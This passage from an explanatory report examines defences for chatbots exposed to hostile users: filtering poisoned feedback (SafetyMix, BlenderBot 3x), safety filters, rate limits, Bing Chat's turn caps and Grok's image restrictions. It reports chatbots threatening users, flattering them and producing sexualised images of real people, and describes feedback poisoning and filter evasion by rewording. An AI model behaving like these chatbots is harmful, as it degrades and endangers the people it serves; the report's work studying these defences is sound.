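A shutdown of about 44 hours partly tested Li's reading of the timing. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and those paying close attention could do so first. Accounts that posted irregularly made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports Li's reading but does not prove that people wrote or requested particular posts. Irregular accounts were no more likely to show other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content reveal different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that one of the measures is poor.

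*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found more conflict in a thread's later replies when its early posts were hostile. A divisive subject could have produced both the early hostility and the later conflict, but the pattern resembles what happened when Grok read hostile threads on X. The agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying instead.

The platform may have made it easier for hostile posts to spread. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents almost never voted posts down and finds no evidence that they enforced community rules, but *MoltNet* found that agents did object in words when others broke a community's customs. Both findings could be true if the objections didn't affect a post's ranking or visibility. In a simulation of a different social network, *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) found that an agent's own likes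 could lead the platform to show it more and more planted posts.

Moltbook posts may also affect chatbots that never visit the forum. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that the agents interacted only weakly, but that fine-tuning a model on their posts lowered its scores for alignment and factual accuracy. If developers train a model on such posts, later deleting them from the forum will not undo their effect on the model.

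## Learning from users while discounting the hostile ones

A chatbot that learns from its users receives both useful corrections and sabotage, and developers often can't tell which is which from a single message. Someone who marks a veiled insult as acceptable may have missed the insult or may want the chatbot to learn it. Ignoring all feedback would lose the corrections, but accepting all of it may let a single account change the model for everyone, as Hillel and colleagues showed.

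A user's other messages provide more evidence of whether their feedback is reliable. Anyone can mislabel one message by accident, but someone who mislabels eight out of ten is probably careless or hostile. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer could use such patterns to keep the honest feedback and discard the rest.

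### Simulated helpers and hostile users

The test, called SafetyMix, trained a small safety classifier on labels from simulated users. Half were helpers, who labelled every message correctly as safe or unsafe, and half were hostile. The messages came from paid workers in an earlier study, who had written some of them to be hard to classify, for example by being abusive without using rude words. Each user had about ten messages. In the main test, hostile users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The classifier learned from only 200 messages, because with more data the task would have been too easy to show differences between methods.

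The most successful defence combines removal by user and by message:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, and have it label the part left out. Repeat this until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. This is cross-validation.
2. Compare the predictions with the users' labels, and treat each disagreement as suspicious.
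3. If a user's share of disagreements exceeds a set limit, remove everything from that user.
4. From the remaining users, remove only the messages on which the model disagrees with the label.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

It helps to judge users on many messages rather than one. Suppose the checking model is right 80% of the time. It will disagree with a helper on about two messages in ten, and with a hostile user on about seven. If the model's mistakes are independent, removing everyone with more than five disagreements in ten will remove fewer than 1% of helpers and about 80% of hostile users. A single disagreement is much weaker evidence, because the model will also disagree with one in five of a helper's labels.

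The table gives the final classifier's error, averaged over safe and unsafe test messages so that guessing would give an error of 50%. Perfect removal means deleting all the bad data and nothing else, which is possible only in a simulation.

| Hostile users' behaviour | No defence | Removal by message | Removal by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile users | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
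| Give most messages the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with harder messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Label most messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Submit only subtle unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

In the main test, the combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, while removing whole users without checking individual messages cut it only to 23%. Hostile users in this test label a fifth of their messages correctly, and removing those users discards their correct labels too. When all users were honest, the combined method raised the error by one percentage point.

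### Scoring a message together with its author

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which lets a user's record count for or against each message without condemning everything the user wrote. It gives each message x a score:

score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the checking model assigns to the label, safe or unsafe, that the user gave x, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the message counts relative to the user's record, and removes messages that score below a threshold.

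Suppose a user marks "That plan will get killed in the meeting" as safe, and the word "killed" misleads the model into a 60% probability that the message is unsafe. Then f(x) is 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 a check of the message alone would delete a correct label. If the model usually agrees with this user, so that g is 0.9, and α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the label stays. The same label from a user with a g of 0.3 would score 0.35 and go. Setting α to 1 ignores the user's record altogether. (Ju and colleagues write that α = 0 does this, which does not match their formula.)

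The soft score had an error of 15% in the main test, slightly worse than the combined method, but it did no harm when everyone was a helper. The researchers also tried it on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. These users had not labelled anything, so the researchers scored the messages with an existing safety classifier. Taking each user's other messages into account made it easier to find the messages that paid raters considered bad. This supports the idea that bad behaviour clusters by user, but rude messages are easier to find than dishonest labels.

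### Subtle abuse that is always marked safe

The defence fails when hostile users submit only subtle unsafe text and mark all of it safe. The combined method then has an error of 28%, compared with 21% with no defence, and removing whole users raises the error to 38%. Perfect removal gives an error of 5%, so enough good data remained to train on, and the difficulty is identifying which users to remove.

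The checking model learns from the same labels it is supposed to check. In this test the helpers wrote only ordinary messages, so every subtly abusive message was labelled "safe", and the model had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse to learn from. Its predictions therefore tend to match the hostile users' labels. They may also start to contradict the labels of helpers who correctly mark a message as unsafe, and the defence then deletes the helpers' labels.

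The detection figures fit this explanation. Removal by message found fewer than a third of the bad labels, and fewer than a third of the labels it removed were bad. The combined method found roughly two-thirds of the bad labels, but about a third of the labels it removed were honest. If those honest labels were mostly correct examples of unsafe text, the final classifier lost the most useful examples, whereas ordinary training kept them all. The published figures don't show which honest labels the method removed, so this last step is an inference.

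Real users also sometimes praise a chatbot for unsafe answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that, in two large collections of conversations, messages leading to praise were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random. A developer who treats praise as a sign of a good answer would collect unsafe text marked safe, although these users may not have been trying to corrupt the model.

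### Training on BlenderBot 3's conversations

Meta applied some of these ideas when it used the public trial of BlenderBot 3 to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first compared several ways of using the conversations on a version with 3 billion parameters. The quality score below is the percentage of replies that a reward model rated good:

| Added to the training data | Quality score |
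|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% |
| Chatbot replies with users' votes | 85.1% |
| Chatbot replies labelled by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% |

Imitating all the users made the chatbot worse, probably partly because some were hostile and partly because people talk to a chatbot differently from how it should talk to them. The reward model helped by labelling the replies that nobody had voted on. Training then made good replies more likely, and made bad ones less likely by favouring other words the model might have used.

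The reward model also graded the results, so part of the rise may come from the chatbot learning to write replies that this model scores highly. A score for word overlap with replies written by the laboratory's staff also rose, but only from 16.5 to 17.5. Ratings of the full-size version are better evidence. After three rounds of training, paid raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These tests used only conversations with safe earlier messages, so they don't show how the full-size model behaved with hostile users.

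Meta used each user's past behaviour to filter training data in two places. When training a reward model on users' votes alone, it removed people who disagreed with the model's predictions too often, which raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Replacing the 94,428 votes with 22,928 judgements from paid raters raised accuracy to 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those judgements raised it to 89.2%. Using a smaller set of trusted labels improved accuracy much more than filtering the untrusted ones. For the full-size chatbot, Meta also discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had produced unsafe messages. It published no comparison without this filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

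### Training in safe replies

A higher quality score did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the 3-billion-parameter baseline's replies safe, but only 59.8% of those from the version trained with the reward model. The percentages suggest about 500 test replies per version, so some of this gap may be chance. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations: the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe.

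They then tried replacing each unsafe reply in the training data with a polite request to change the subject, much as Optimus replaces toxic ones. The table shows how this affected safety in the most hostile conversations and the general quality score:

| Version | Safe replies, most hostile conversations | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Unsafe replies used only as bad examples | 64.8% | 71.3% |
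| One fixed safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Safe replies that name the subject | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| The same, with examples of when not to use them | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Using unsafe replies only as bad examples taught the chatbot what to avoid but not what to say instead, and it often became incoherent. When trained to use a single fixed reply, it constantly changed the subject, even in harmless conversations, and its quality score collapsed. Varying the wording and naming the sensitive subject solved most of this problem. The researchers solved the rest by also training the chatbot not to change the subject in safe conversations. In this last version, safety training did not lower the quality score, although word overlap with the staff's replies fell slightly, from 17.5 to 17.2.

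The same safety classifier selected the unsafe replies for training and scored the results, so 99.6% probably overstates the true rate. Abuse that the classifier can't recognise would get through both steps. Changing the subject also keeps the chatbot from insulting anyone, but does little for a user who needs help with a sensitive subject.

### Letting a stronger model check the feedback

These models are old and small by current standards. The classifier in SafetyMix had 128 million parameters, and its checking model had to learn to recognise abuse from the suspect labels. Developers can now use a large model that already recognises much subtle abuse. Using one should weaken the attack that defeated the combined method, though no one seems to have published a repeat of SafetyMix with a current model.

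Meta researchers, including two who had worked on BlenderBot 3x, used such a check in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. When a user complains about an answer, their method has the model rewrite it and trains the model to prefer the rewrite. To avoid learning from harmful requests, the method discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. The reward model also receives a summary of what the user has liked in the past. SafetyMix used a user's history to help the developer decide whether to believe him, but here it helps the chatbot please him. If a user has often asked for cruel jokes, the check might approve a rewrite that makes a joke crueller.

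A model's judgement can also be too strict. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without users' feedback. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The researchers then took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

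The likely reason is that models have trouble judging what they can't fix themselves. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help and 72.2% of the time on problems where it needed feedback. A developer who discards every correction a model disagrees with would therefore lose many of the most valuable ones. The figures from real conversations are less certain than those from a parallel test with planted errors, because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers. But even with planted errors, the stronger model chose the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time.

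### Comparing users with one another

If several people rate the same answers, a developer can estimate their reliability without trusting a checking model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, start with a guess at which answer in each pair is better. They work out how often each rater agrees with those guesses, revise the guesses to give reliable raters more influence, and repeat until the estimates settle. Standard preference training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree, using

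s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the weighted vote, a measure of disagreement that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. For a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters, s is only 0.03. If the three in the majority each have a reliability of 0.9 and the other two 0.4, the majority holds 77% of the weight and s rises to 0.22. The method then converts s into a training weight that never falls below one half, so disputed votes still count for something.

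Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard preference training. But their method needs several ratings of the same pair of replies, which are hard to get from private chats because usually only one person reads each reply. The method could also treat a group of hostile users as reliable if they vote alike.

Users who disagree with the rest may also be honest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent ratings often don't express a real preference, in which case removing them may be an improvement. Either way, excluding unreliable people can change what a chatbot learns to treat as harmful.

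Methods that discount malicious participants can also exclude honest ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) reports a test in which five honest and two malicious participants trained a shared model to classify news, each sending updates based on their own data. The paper's method reduced the weight of both malicious participants to almost zero and kept all five honest ones. An older method, FoolsGold, also suppressed the malicious pair but ignored one honest participant for most of the training.

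### Hostile majorities and attackers who adapt

Comparing raters with one another can't work if most of them may be hostile. Suppose eight raters call an answer good and two call it bad. The answer is good if the eight are honest and bad if only the two are, but the votes are the same in both cases. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, conclude that the developer then needs some outside source of truth, such as occasional checks by a trusted expert. (In the example their printed proof uses, the votes would actually differ between the two cases, but the simpler argument holds whenever the honest raters could be either the majority or the minority.)

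They also let trust depend on the subject, since someone may give accurate feedback on arithmetic and misleading feedback on politics. In a simulation with ten raters, two were honest, three were honest on some subjects and reversed their ratings on others, and five approved of everything. Taking the median rating, a common protection against a few bad raters, worked even worse than ordinary averaging. A method that learned when to trust each rater did well when it could check about 5% of cases against the truth, but failed when it could check fewer than 1%.

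Ghasemi and Crowley argue that trusting a dishonest rater is worse than ignoring an honest one, because the first leaves a lasting error in what the model learns, while the second only reduces the data it learns from. SafetyMix suggests an exception when a filter mostly ignores honest people who report subtle abuse, since the remaining data will then be skewed as well as smaller.

The hostile users in these simulations also followed fixed patterns. A cleverer one could build up trust by labelling easy messages correctly, then mislabel the few that mattered. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the damage from an attacker who watches the model as it learns and adapts each contribution. They assume the attacker may know everything about the model but controls only a fixed share of the data. A developer can then choose training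 settings that lower this limit, though the model usually performs somewhat worse when nobody attacks. So far the method covers only simple models, including a basic reward model for helpfulness, and the researchers leave deep learning for future work.

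## Filters, usage limits and restricted access

The methods in the previous section control what a model learns from its users. An operator can also check the model's inputs and outputs, limit how much each person uses it, or limit who can use it. These measures don't require retraining the chatbot, so an operator can apply them within hours of a scandal.

### Topic blocks, input filters and output filters

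A topic block gives a fixed answer, or none, when a message mentions a listed subject. Tay, for example, gave canned answers about Eric Garner. This keeps users from using the context to steer what the chatbot says about that subject. Blocks are easy to build and predictable, but people can reword a request, as Luda's users did with euphemisms, and anyone with an honest question about the subject gets no useful answer.

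In January 2026 X stopped Grok's account on the platform from making pictures of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Among the requests behind the sexualised images that Fontana and colleagues confirmed a few weeks later, 5.2% asked for swimwear and 60.4% asked in some way for more revealing clothes. The swimwear figure may be low because the block worked, but users still got sexualised images by asking for revealing clothes in other ways.

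An input filter uses a safety classifier to check a user's message before the model processes it. The operator can also keep flagged messages out of later training, so the filter can protect both the context and learning after release. However, the message alone may look harmless. In 28.4% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user wanted a particular costume, and typically attached a picture of it and asked Grok to put it on someone. A text-only filter would miss many of these. An operator also has to filter retrieved pages or exclude their sources to keep out other people's posts.

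An output filter checks the chatbot's reply before anyone sees it. It doesn't stop user content from reaching the model, but it can block harmful replies caused by that content, whether it arrived through training text or another route. To catch a yea-sayer, a chatbot that agrees with harmful messages, the filter must also check the message that the chatbot is answering.

Filters inconvenience ordinary users when they block acceptable content by mistake. The model that Fontana and colleagues used to find sexualised images flagged 2,643 conversations, but the human annotator confirmed only 1,526 of them, so 42% of the flags were false alarms. If X had used the same model as an output filter, it would have blocked about 2.3% of the acceptable images. Blocking that many may be reasonable to stop sexual abuse, but it would be hard to justify for stopping mild rudeness.

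### Retraining BlenderBot 3's filter

Paid raters judged messages from BlenderBot 3's public trial, and Meta retrained the chatbot's safety classifier on those messages. Xu and colleagues measured the old and new versions with the F1 score, which combines the share of bad messages a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Test messages | Old filter | Retrained filter |
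|---|---|---|
| From the public trial | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Paid workers' conversations with chatbots | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Paid workers' ordinary messages | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Paid workers' messages meant to fool a filter | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The first row exaggerates the improvement because the old filter was running during the trial. Suppose the chatbot wrote 100 bad replies and the filter stopped 90. The trial data would contain only the ten it missed, so the old filter would score zero on them. Its actual score was probably well above zero because the data also included users' messages, which the filter could flag without removing them from the record.

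The other rows don't have this problem, since the old filter wasn't used to select those messages. The retrained filter did about as well as the old one on three of the sets and clearly worse on the messages meant to fool it. The retraining therefore seems to have fixed the faults that BlenderBot 3's users exposed, without making the filter better at recognising abuse in general.

Better scores on stored messages also do not guarantee fewer bad replies in use. Meta later tried the same chatbot on the public website with the new filter, and users marked 0.15% of its messages as inappropriate, compared with 0.10% in the main trial. The later figure probably comes from no more than 20 complaints, and complaints were already an unreliable measure, so the increase does not show that the filter got worse. The evidence for the new filter therefore comes almost entirely from stored messages.

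Filters also need updating because abuse changes. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small toxicity filter on older comments and tested it on newer ones. They then updated it with 800 examples, chosen mainly because the filter was likely to get them wrong. On later comments from the same source, the updated filter caught 88% of toxic comments, up from 85%. The published averages imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless comments both before and after the update.

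A harder test used DynaHate, a collection that includes hate speech written to get past classifiers. The share of toxic posts caught rose from 71% to 85%, but by the same calculation the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, a rate that would make a chatbot unusable. The researchers had also reset the filter's threshold on the new data, so part of the change may come from flagging more posts overall.

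### A filter that learns from users' reports

Retraining requires many labelled messages, but users report only some of a filter's mistakes. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a way to improve a filter from such reports without changing its parameters. Their filter decides whether an AI agent may go ahead with an action, such as sharing somebody's personal information. It works in a daily cycle:

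1. During the day, a language model allows or refuses each action, and the system stores the mistakes that users report.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger model turns the reports into general rules. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information. Where similar cases had different correct answers, the system also writes narrower rules describing the difference.
3. The next day, the filter looks up the rules relevant to each case and reads them before deciding.

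A general rule takes effect only when enough reports support it. The system calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability, one that the true value should exceed with 95% probability. If s reports support the rule and none contradict it, the estimate is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

Four supporting reports give an estimate of 0.549, just below the threshold of 0.55, and a fifth raises it to 0.607. A rule with one contradicting report needs about seven supporting ones to reach the threshold. A simple percentage would not require this much support, since a rule with one supporting report and no contradicting ones would already score 100%.

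Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on two tests of privacy judgements and one of harmful requests to agents. In some runs they reversed a share of the reports at random. The table gives the average F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Filter | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules, used without a threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
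| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The threshold matters most when reports are unreliable. Removing it lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.959 when every report was correct, but from 0.917 to 0.854 when a fifth were wrong.

Random errors are much easier to withstand than a campaign of false reports. The method counts reports regardless of who sent them, so five false reports that agree could put a bad rule into use. The simulation also included reports only on cases that the filter had decided wrongly, so a reversed report endorsed an existing mistake. A hostile user of a real service could also complain about correct decisions. Limiting how much each person's reports count, or discounting unreliable users as in SafetyMix, might help, but Kim and colleagues did not test either measure, and they did not test LiSA on abusive conversations.

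Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which reports of non-consensual sexual images on X led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

### Limits on how much one account can send

A rate limit mainly affects learning after release and training on votes, because it restricts how much one account can contribute. In an invented example, 5,000 ordinary users send a chatbot 10 messages each, close to the average in a BlenderBot 3 conversation, and 200 hostile users send 200 each. The developer trains the chatbot on all of these messages.

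| | Ordinary messages | Hostile messages | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50,000 | 40,000 | 44% |
| Cap of 20 per account | 50,000 | 4,000 | 7% |
| The same cap, ten times as many hostile accounts | 50,000 | 40,000 | 44% |

The cap does not affect these ordinary users, and it removes nine-tenths of the hostile messages. But if opening accounts is free, the hostile users can send as many messages as before by opening nine more accounts each.

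The cap also helps less if the number of bad examples matters more than their share, as it did in the backdoor experiments, where 250 documents were enough at every model size. A chat message is much shorter than those documents, so the figure does not carry over directly. But if a few hundred messages were enough, the remaining 4,000 would be far too many. To get down to 200, the developer would have to accept only one message per account, which would also discard 90% of the ordinary messages.

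Real users vary more than those in the example, and a cap on chatting would restrict enthusiasts as well as vandals. A developer could avoid this by letting people chat as much as they like but training on at most 20 messages from each account, which would produce the same training data as a cap on chatting. This seems a sensible precaution for any chatbot that learns from its users, though it would not reduce the number of harmful replies users can obtain in the meantime.

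A cap on chatting gives each hostile user fewer attempts, but it does not prevent a harmful reply to a first message. The chatbot Luda, for example, gave a harmful reply to a single question about lesbians.

Tay's accidental return on 30 March 2016 showed how a limit can itself go wrong. Microsoft put the chatbot back online while testing it, and Tay was soon tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. This seems to be a warning for users who send too many messages. Each tweet mentioned Tay's own username, so Tay may have treated its warnings as new messages and answered them with more warnings. The tweets reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again. A limit on Tay's own posts would have stopped the repeated tweets, whatever their cause.

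### Bing Chat's limits on conversation length

Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, opened to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days it had threatened users and, in a two-hour conversation, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him.

Microsoft reported in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce repetitive or provoked replies, and it gave two likely reasons. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of the user's messages. Something similar to the second problem happened with Grok in hostile threads two years later, except that xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone.

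On 17 February, Microsoft's second *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and one answer). After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. The session cap suited the problem Microsoft had described, because it stopped earlier messages from accumulating and making the chatbot's replies worse. The daily cap did less to address that problem, since a user could still spread 50 turns over ten new conversations.

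Microsoft published no count of bad replies before and after the cap. It also made other changes at about the same time, such as having the chatbot end the conversation when asked about its feelings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the cap contributed. Some threats did not obviously depend on a long chat. When Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, the chatbot found his tweet through a web search and called him a potential threat.

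To show that the cap would inconvenience few people, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages are 25 turns, so the second figure leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns. Many users complained, and some called the chatbot useless. The company soon raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised to restore longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It later allowed 30 turns per session.

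### Paid access to Grok's image tools

X restricted its image tools after a much larger failure. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images there between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Minnesota court later cited a figure of 65%, which was higher because it also included men and children.

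X had already offered the tools free with daily limits for each account, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). These limits evidently did not prevent the flood of sexualised images, perhaps because so many people took part. In later data, Fontana and colleagues identified 839 users responsible for the 1,526 cases in their sample. A stricter limit that stopped each user after one sexualised image would have prevented 687 of those cases, or 45%.

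On 8 January X began limiting the tools to paying subscribers. The next day, Nolan (2026) described the change in Fortune as a response to widespread condemnation. Requiring payment strengthens a usage cap because people can no longer avoid it by opening free accounts. At $8 a month each, the 1,800 extra accounts in the invented example would cost $14,400 a month. Payment details can also help an operator identify an abuser. But someone who wants a picture of one particular woman pays only $8, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that subscribers could still tag Grok under strangers' photographs and ask for such images.

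Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple ways around the restriction within hours. The standalone Grok app also remained free. The following week, X announced a wider ban on revealing images of real people, but that ban did not cover the app or Grok's website either.

Harm on X itself fell. Conger and colleagues wrote that the paid restriction significantly reduced the number of images, though they gave no figure. AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire dropped from about half in late December to below 10% on 13–14 January. Since both the number of images and the share of revealing ones fell, the total number of revealing images must have fallen too.

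It is harder to say how much the payment requirement contributed to this. By itself, it would reduce the number of images, but it would change the share that were revealing only if subscribers wanted different pictures from other users. The fall in the share looks more like the effect of filters, and AI Forensics took it as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. Fontana and colleagues found a rate of about 3% in February and March, but this isn't comparable with the earlier figures because they counted only confirmed requests to sexualise a real person. Their finding does show that the abuse continued for weeks after both restrictions.

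Some of the abuse may also have moved to Grok's app and website, which AI Forensics found could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make there in private. Such a move would still spare victims some of the harm, because on X Grok posted each image as a reply that anyone could see.

The restriction shut out everyone who did not subscribe, including people who only wanted to brighten a holiday photograph. By the broader estimate, about a third of the images in the surge were not sexualised. A filter that refused only harmful requests would have let people with harmless ones continue.

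### Staged release, delayed learning and rollback

Researchers have tested filters on stored messages, and outsiders measured Grok's images before and after X's restrictions. The evidence for staged release, delayed learning and rollback consists only of individual cases and plausible arguments. No one seems to have compared otherwise identical chatbots with and without these measures.

In a staged release, the operator admits a few users at first and more as it repairs faults. This limits how many people a fault can reach by any route. Bing Chat's preview partly succeeded because it revealed the problem with long chats before the general public had access. Microsoft argued that learning about such problems "can't be done solely in the lab". Other trials were falsely reassuring, including BlenderBot 3's early advertising trial and OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

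Small trials also miss rare faults. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one example. If it does so in one in 10,000, the chance is below 10%. An operator can improve the odds by inviting people to attack the chatbot during the trial, though everyone else then has to wait longer for access.

Delayed learning means collecting users' messages and votes for a while before training on them, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. It gives the developer time to remove hostile contributions and test the new model before releasing it. The delay helps only if the developer makes these checks, and it also postpones honest corrections. It doesn't control what users put in the chatbot's context, so even a chatbot that never learns from its users can still repeat what they dictate.

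A rollback restores an earlier version of the model, the system prompt or the surrounding software. It can reverse harmful learning if the operator has kept a clean copy, but users lose any improvements made since that copy was made. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o after deciding to do so. Speed matters more for a chatbot that posts in public. During the January flood, Grok published about 20,000 images an hour.

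Restoring the model does not remove what it has already published. The model can retrieve that material through a web search, as Grok did when users asked for its surname.
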